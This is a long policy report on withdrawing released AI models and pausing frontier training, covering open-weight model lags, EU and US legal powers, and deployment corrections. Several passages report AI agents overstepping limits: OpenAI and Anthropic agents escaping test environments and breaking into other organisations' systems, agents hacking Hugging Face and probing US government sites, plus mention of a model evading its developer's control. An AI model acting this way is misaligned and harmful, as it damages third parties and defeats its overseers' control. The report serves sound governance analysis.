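Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been public for much longer when Runway took down its official Hugging Face page in August 2024. The date comes from a notice by the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai, *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse material. The timing alone can't establish Runway's motive, though the headline's question is reasonable.

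The removal broke links in software that used the model's old address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user named aki0327 reported no longer being able to download the model to train a custom version. Another user replied with the address of a copy with the same content. The files there date from early September 2024, so a replacement was available within weeks. DeepInfra still listed the model a year after the removal, and a separate archive copy was online in July 2026.

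### DeepSeek on other companies' servers

Italy's and South Korea's restrictions on the DeepSeek app, and the bans on using it on official devices, left the published weights in circulation. The research group Epoch AI has tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, an American host, as well as through DeepSeek's own service. Britain's AI Security Institute avoided DeepSeek's service when it tested the newer V4-Pro for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

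This is compatible with the purpose of many of the restrictions. Italy's regulator objected to the way DeepSeek's companies handled Italians' data. AISI points out that an organisation can host an open-weight model privately and send no data back to the developer. An order meant to keep officials' documents away from DeepSeek has therefore worked if the officials switch to a copy on their own department's servers. If a commercial host ran the copy instead, that company would see the documents, and the department would have to trust it.

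Some objections to a model apply wherever it runs. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, treats the capabilities of Chinese systems as a threat and stresses that developers release them with open weights. Removing an app would barely reduce that threat. The wording of an order matters because DeepSeek is the name of a company, an app and a family of models. An official who uses DeepSeek V3.2 through Fireworks would break a ban on the models but not a ban on the app.

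### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models also limit what an authority can achieve by suspending a closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private. Even a complete suspension withholds a capability only until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

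Epoch AI estimated that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the time since. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

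Government evaluators have found longer gaps for some models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall capabilities and one from four months earlier in cyber capabilities. AISI estimates the gap in cyber skills for leading open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the newer GLM-5.3.

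| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general benchmarks, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capabilities, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

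Much of the disagreement about how far open models lag comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't obtain. Open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. A fair current estimate of the gap is about three months on public general benchmarks and six or seven in cybersecurity, and it is likely longer on unfamiliar work.

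If G is the gap and a is the time since the closed model's release when the suspension begins, then:

longest time the capability is withheld ≈ G − a

Once a exceeds G, people can already download an equivalent model. Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic switched it off in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and its weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release. An indefinite suspension could therefore have withheld that level of general ability for at most about 145 days.

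A rival closed model may replace the suspended one sooner than an open model can. Less than two weeks after the June order, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A suspension might slow the open models if their developers train on the closed model's answers, as Anthropic has accused several of doing. The gap between closed and open models was measured when closed models were mostly available, so it may be larger during a long suspension.

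Anthropic created such a delay in April 2026 when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model with similar abilities was available with open weights. They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. Barry's estimate, however, suggests that GLM-5.3 may still have been behind Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners' early results suggest that a delay of this length can be useful.

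In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that critics warn safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. A developer can extend a delay like this only until it releases the weights.

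It takes months to build a model into software and get it through security approval. By the time a closed model is embedded, an open-weight equivalent often exists. Switching off the closed model would still force customers to redo a lot of work, but those willing to do it would lose little capability.

### What withdrawal still achieves

404 Media concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". That is probably true of the files, but withdrawing the model can still have an effect, because most people need more than the files to use a large model.

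The first obstacle to running a downloaded model is hardware. The smallest WizardLM-2 model has about seven billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one good gaming graphics card. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they need 1,100 gigabytes, more than thirty times the memory of such a card. This obstacle shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance frontier models had a year or less earlier.

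Until then, most people who want to use a very large model need a host, and hosts charge little. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised price, against about $85 with Claude Opus. If every commercial host dropped the model, a user would have to rent or buy a powerful server and set it up. A well-funded company could do that easily, but many hobbyists would give up or choose another model. No study has measured this effect, and the two withdrawals in 2024 provide no evidence of it because commercial hosts kept offering the models.

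Some evidence suggests that downloads of a model fall as it ages. In April 2025, about seven months after Runway removed the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face listed 3.77 million downloads of the main replacement copy. By November the count had fallen 37%, to 2.36 million. The count for a companion version, which fills in parts of an existing picture, fell 86%, from 3.31 million to 476,000. These counts can fall because they cover a recent period rather than the whole life of the files.

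Runway's removal can't explain the fall, since the copy stayed online throughout. People had better image generators by then, and the uploader of Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* describes the model as several major generations behind. Some users may also have moved to other copies. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system can fetch the same file many times, and someone who saved it in 2022 never has to download it again. Still, the three-year-old model had more than two million recent downloads over a year after its official removal, which shows that use declines slowly as a model ages.

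People may replace language models sooner when they use them for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. R1 was DeepSeek's celebrated model of January 2025, and they contrast it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The claim is surely an exaggeration, but a programmer has little reason to keep an old model when a better one is free.

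A model's ageing gives much less protection against someone who wants a particular harmful result. A person making abuse images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs only a model that will produce them, even if better image generators exist. Newer models with stronger safeguards may refuse, which gives that person a reason to keep the old one.

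## Legal powers and preparations for withdrawing a released frontier model

An authority can withdraw a frontier model from the market only if it has the legal power to do so and acts while the developer still controls every copy. The European Union has a law that grants this power but has not yet used it to withdraw a model. In June 2026, the United States forced Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a law that may not authorize such an action.

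### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models and puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The Commission's *Article 93* page sets out its strongest power, which is to ask a provider, where "necessary and appropriate", to limit a model's availability in the EU, take it off the market or recall it.

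Before a model is ordered withdrawn, the AI Office can ask for documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and take no further action.

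Few of these steps are compulsory. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" only when it demands measures to reduce a risk. Read literally, Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal, even though that is the harshest measure. A court would probably still expect good evidence that a withdrawal was necessary. Providers can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page shows.

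The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added a faster route in July. The Commission can now order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must show that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and that the provider appears at first sight to have infringed the Act. The Commission could not use this route if a model turned out to be dangerous even though its provider had followed every rule. A provider might also challenge the route, because the Commission adopted it under articles that deal with evaluations and fines.

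A provider that ignores a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. Even a large fine might not always be enough to make a provider comply. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, but if the model earned €2 billion a year in Europe, that would be less than four months of the model's European sales.

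These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

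The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, but the Commission says it has so far only requested information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers testing. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if customers were already using the model.

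The EU AI Office may have trouble gathering evidence quickly. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In its guidance on the new powers, the Commission describes informal talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", and it has little alternative with so few staff.

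### The export-control letter

The US government's June order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company it needs a licence to export something, with immediate effect. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the June order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

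The legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users, in the United States or abroad, only sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users never saw the model's parameters or code, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use.

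The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another basis, that some answers, such as information needed to build hacking tools, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

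The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted access for nearly all foreign nationals. At least one company sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question may stay open until Commerce sends another such letter.

Even if the courts accepted the government's reading, export controls would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model completely. They restrict only foreigners, so a provider that checked passports could comply with the same letter and keep serving its American customers, including any who wanted to misuse the model. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so most open-weight models would seem to be exempt. Giving foreign employees the model's parameters would be the clearest case of an export, but Rozenshtein warns that banning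 this could exclude researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

The procedure has few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials can therefore act quickly, but they can also act against one company on evidence that nobody outside the government has tested. That is a concern here because Judge Lin had found in March that the administration's earlier measures against Anthropic appeared designed to punish the company.

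### The executive order and the bills

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a scheme for developers to show the government their frontier models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The government gets access for up to 30 days, down from the 90 that officials had considered, according to Mondaq. The scheme does not require a company to withdraw a model after release.

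Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part in the voluntary early-access scheme. The June letter has therefore made it harder for them to refuse. But early access can't replace a power to withdraw a model, because the government tested Fable 5 before its launch and still wanted it withdrawn three days after the launch.

Congress is considering firmer rules. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A year-long violation would cost at most about $91 million, far less than the EU's maximum fine for a large developer. In the House, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act.

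Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model's release or use could be blocked only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. The department could then go to court, and a judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

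The June dispute shows how much a judge's decision would depend on the facts. On Anthropic's account, the bypass was too minor for any judge to find an imminent billion-dollar risk. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a "cyber weapon" work, and a judge who believed him might have blocked the model.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Whether it would make blocking harder depends partly on whether the June letter was lawful under the export rules. If it was, a court hearing would be a new obstacle, but if it wasn't, the draft would give the government a power it lacks. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety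 bill after a safety backlash*).

The word "imminent" is the draft bill's biggest weakness. A model that makes biological weapons slightly easier to build might cause a disaster within the next five years, but nobody could call that disaster imminent in any particular week. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects what the law achieves to depend on definitions like this one and on the burden of proof. The best argument for a demanding test is that a government could use a looser one against a company it disliked.

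| Power | Who decides | What they have to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 93 | The Commission | That a withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | In force, with no known withdrawal |
| EU interim measure | The Commission | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act | In force, with no known use |
| US "is informed" letter | The Commerce Department | Nothing in public | Used in June, on a disputed legal basis |
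| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of one of three kinds, above the damage or casualty threshold | Under revision |

### Deployment corrections

A legal power to withdraw a model can't be used selectively if the developer has prepared only for a complete shutdown. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out what else a developer could do, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. They reasoned that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that a model can become more dangerous afterwards as people connect it to new tools or find new uses for it.

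*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the range of responses available to developers. The mildest are blocking certain users or limiting how often anyone may use the model. A developer can also remove a capability, such as web browsing, or forbid a type of use. The most severe response is to shut the model down. Developers can combine these measures, for example by removing a feature for the public while keeping it for vetted users.

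The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The developer does most of the work before anything goes wrong, by deciding which warning signs will trigger which response, keeping logs that would reveal those signs, and setting up a team to act on them. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to keep control over access to their models and to make clear to customers that they may restrict a model at short notice. The proposal covers only hosted models.

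They also note that a company might hesitate to withdraw a model because doing so hurts its business, and if competitors keep selling something similar, it loses customers without removing much of the danger. This is the best argument for a legal power that applies to every provider, since a company acting alone bears the whole financial loss.

Developers have since adopted some of these options. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if milder measures could not contain a serious risk. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and nobody outside the company can hold it to an old version. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if they find its risks unacceptable. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant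 providers have signed.

Some of the milder measures are already routine. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, and Fable 5's new filter sends blocked requests to an older model. The public policies are much vaguer about full withdrawal, including which replacement customers would get and how long a hospital would have to switch. A developer that works out these details only after an order arrives will probably end access for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

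### How quickly to withdraw a model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records for night-shift doctors. If access ends at 10pm, staff have to read hundreds of pages themselves or treat patients with less information. Six months' notice would let the hospital test a replacement, but anyone who wants to misuse the model could also keep using it during that time.

A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. If p is the chance that the model causes a disaster in a given week, L is the cost of that disaster, and S is what users would save from one more week's notice, then the extra week is worth giving when:

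S > p × L

With a 1% weekly chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million a week. If another week would save users $30 million, they should have it. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a week and the model should be withdrawn at once. The savings from each extra week also shrink over time, because nearly everyone needs the first week but only the slowest to switch still need the twentieth. Nobody can estimate the weekly chance of disaster well for a new kind of danger. The rule also ignores fairness, since the model's users get the savings while other people may suffer the disaster.

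With an immediate shutdown, nobody has to decide which users or requests are dangerous, and attackers get no warning. The main objection is that it takes the model away from people who were using it to protect others, as the June order did with security teams. It can also break tools that nobody realized depended on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools that called the models indirectly or switched automatically to the newest one. A hospital might discover such a connection only when it stopped working. Officials may also be reluctant to order a shutdown when they should, because they expect this damage.

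Staged restriction removes the dangerous function first and goes further only if that fails. Most users are unaffected, and the developer can easily reverse it if the alarm was false. But it relies on a filter to separate harmful requests from innocent ones, and Grok's continued editing of photographs in January showed that such filters can fail badly. Each stage also takes time, and the authority may spend that time learning that the previous stage didn't work.

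Falling back to an older model keeps customers working while removing the newest abilities. This suits a hosted service because the provider can redirect requests on its own servers. But if the older model has the same dangerous ability, the switch doesn't remove the danger. Anthropic's tests suggested this was the case for the behaviour behind the June order. An older model may also make mistakes that the newer one didn't, and a tired doctor may not notice the change. Greenberg Traurig warns that a substitute may need its own review against a customer's internal policies, contracts and industry regulations. A hospital would therefore have to test its fallback in advance, and the provider should tell users plainly when they are on it.

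Exemptions for critical users protect the people whom a shutdown would hurt most. They are also practical, because a provider can vet a few hundred hospitals and power companies much more easily than millions of customers. The Pentagon's six months to replace Claude were an exemption of this kind. But many firms will claim to be critical, and criminals will try to get the exempt accounts. Exemptions are also dangerous if the model itself is the problem, because a model that evades its developer's control could do more damage in a power company than almost anywhere else.

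The choice should therefore depend on the kind of danger. If the worry is misuse by strangers, the provider can cut off the public at once, move ordinary customers to an older model, and let vetted hospitals keep access for a few weeks, until a fixed date. If the model is acting against its developer's instructions, the hospitals should lose access too, and only preparation can reduce the disruption. None of the legal powers described above requires customers to prepare for losing a model.

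### Contracts with several suppliers

Many advisers recommend that customers have a second supplier ready. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) warns that regulators will ask banks, health services and infrastructure operators about their dependence on a single American AI company. Cornelißen suggests building software so that changing models means editing a setting instead of rebuilding the product. Cornelißen also suggests rehearsing the switch to another provider or to a model on the customer's own servers.

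This arrangement makes it easier to withdraw any one model. The customer loses little, so it has less reason to evade the order or lobby against it, and officials have less reason to delay. In the rule above, S falls because extra notice is worth less to a customer that can switch in an afternoon. A regulator worried about one faulty model should want as many customers as possible to have this arrangement.

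The same contracts make it harder to stop every model of similar ability. An authority has to reach all the suppliers, and the work can continue if even one of them doesn't stop. If each of four suppliers had an independent 90% chance of stopping on time, the chance that all four would do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A copy of an open-weight model on the customer's own servers is even harder for the authority to stop.

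Reliable backups also encourage customers to depend on AI more. A bank that worries about losing its only model may keep staff who can do the work by hand. If it has three suppliers, it may decide it no longer needs those staff. An order to give up one model would then barely disrupt the bank, but an order covering all three could stop its work.

Regulators could reduce this conflict by asking critical organisations to show that they can both change suppliers and work for a time without any frontier model. Many hospitals already have paper procedures for when their electronic records fail. Keeping similar procedures for AI would cost money every year, and staff would have to practise them. But it would preserve some of the ability to stop using AI that organisations lose when they rely on a second supplier as a backup.

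## Pausing the training and internal use of more capable systems

A developer can also hold a model back before any customer depends on it. It can decline to release a finished model, keep its own staff from using it, or not train it at all. People call all three a pause, but each restricts different people, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others.

| What stops | Who must comply | What outsiders can see | Who already depends on it |
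|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer and the companies that resell its models | Whether anyone can buy access | Hardly anyone, apart from selected early users |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and the AI agents they run | Almost nothing, without somebody inside the company | The developer's researchers, once they have started using the model |
| Training | The developer and anyone else with enough chips | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing | Nobody uses the model yet, though investors and staff are counting on it |

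In autumn 2026, Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved, limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing, and put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

Pauses in training, internal use and release are easy to confuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to a model's release and to employees' use of it. But Amodei's own paragraph, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), applies the six weeks to pretraining, which moved from November to January.

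### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree on a pause.

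More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI developer, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but the company had not yet started, so this hardly counted as compliance. Because the letter was a request with no penalty, its failure is weak evidence about whether an enforced pause would hold.

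Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act as agents, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are good enough to study and that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause only when a model fails. The developer of that model would stop certain research and tell the others, who would stop related work too. They would study the danger, add safeguards and resume only once the model met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise this: public pressure alone, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal duty. An agreement between competitors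 to hold back products may break competition law, which is one reason to involve the state.

OpenAI stopped training more capable systems after a test in July 2026 in which its agents hacked into Hugging Face, but no agreement required its rivals to stop as well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants a much longer halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers urged governments to build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to stop dangerous AI development. Later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed a treaty led by the United States and China.

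The MIRI treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal under supervision. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times MIRI's limit, to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The treaty would therefore forbid training new models on that scale. People could keep using existing models that inspectors considered safe. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because better methods would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the limit.

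In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. The statement names no enforcer and sets no measurable limit, so a developer could accept it and keep training by arguing that its next model would not be superintelligent.

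Pressure from inside the companies grew in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes an open letter in which more than a thousand AI lab employees asked for government support for the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

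Two of the newer proposals would slow training without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have companies disclose what they use their chips for, have an independent auditor check the figures, and cap the share used to make models more capable. In their example, the cap would cut that share from 64% to 15% and move the freed chips to serving customers and safety research.

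OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. An auditor can check the score, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could cheat. For example, a model that never learned to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

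### What Anthropic's delay is likely to achieve

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the law to set a slower pace and give the government power to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic says it needs the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

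The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The aim is to interrupt a loop in which each new model immediately helps build the next. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

Forecasters have estimated what these measures would buy. The table gives their median estimates.

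| Measure | Delay until | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
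| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Both used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. He also assumes that developers observe the waiting period throughout the years of rapid progress, which is much more than an experiment at one company.

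The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing methods on smaller models, and the big training run will then start from a better recipe. The waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, but researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind. All the researchers switch to the older model, so in the formula for capability retained, e + s × q, s is 1 and q is nearly 1.

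Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14-day waits hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude would reach a dangerous level of capability six generations after rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely each time. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks 14 days would be enough to prevent a runaway loop that nobody reviews.

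Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could be a substantial loss for Anthropic even if everyone else gains only two or three days. A company that starts its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival whose model may be just as dangerous. The waiting periods are also much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. Among these proposals, only Larsen and Dean's 15% cap comes close, with an estimated delay of a year, and they consider even that insufficient.

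### Why a pause may be easier to keep than an ordinary ban

A model that doesn't exist yet has no users. Nobody has rewritten prompts for it, as Palantir's engineers had for Claude, or grown fond of it, as many people had of GPT-4o, and no employee can keep using it on a phone. Pausing training therefore avoids the usual causes of noncompliance, as well as the disruption that makes officials hesitate to order a shutdown.

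A pause on frontier training would also bind only the companies that can train a model near the frontier, perhaps a dozen worldwide. These companies have known addresses, large payrolls and a few cloud suppliers. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, by contrast, applied to a country of nearly 60 million people.

Frontier training is also hard to hide. An H100 chip needs around 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the local power company knows who is buying the electricity.

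A company that is short of computing capacity could pause a training run and use some of the freed chips to serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The revenue from these customers would not make up for falling behind a rival, but it means a pause would cost less than the size of the data centres suggests.

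OpenAI's record shows that a developer can stop training. It did so in July and again in September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the second pause covered internal use of the company's most advanced systems as well as reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

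These pauses were short, and the company alone decided when they ended. Their dates are uncertain. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to stop on Friday 25 September, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days, which would put the start on 20 September. Some of the work may have stopped before the Friday. In comments to Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' early slowdowns a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

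### Why it may be harder

The people who build AI are among those who depend on it most. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed without help about 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours.

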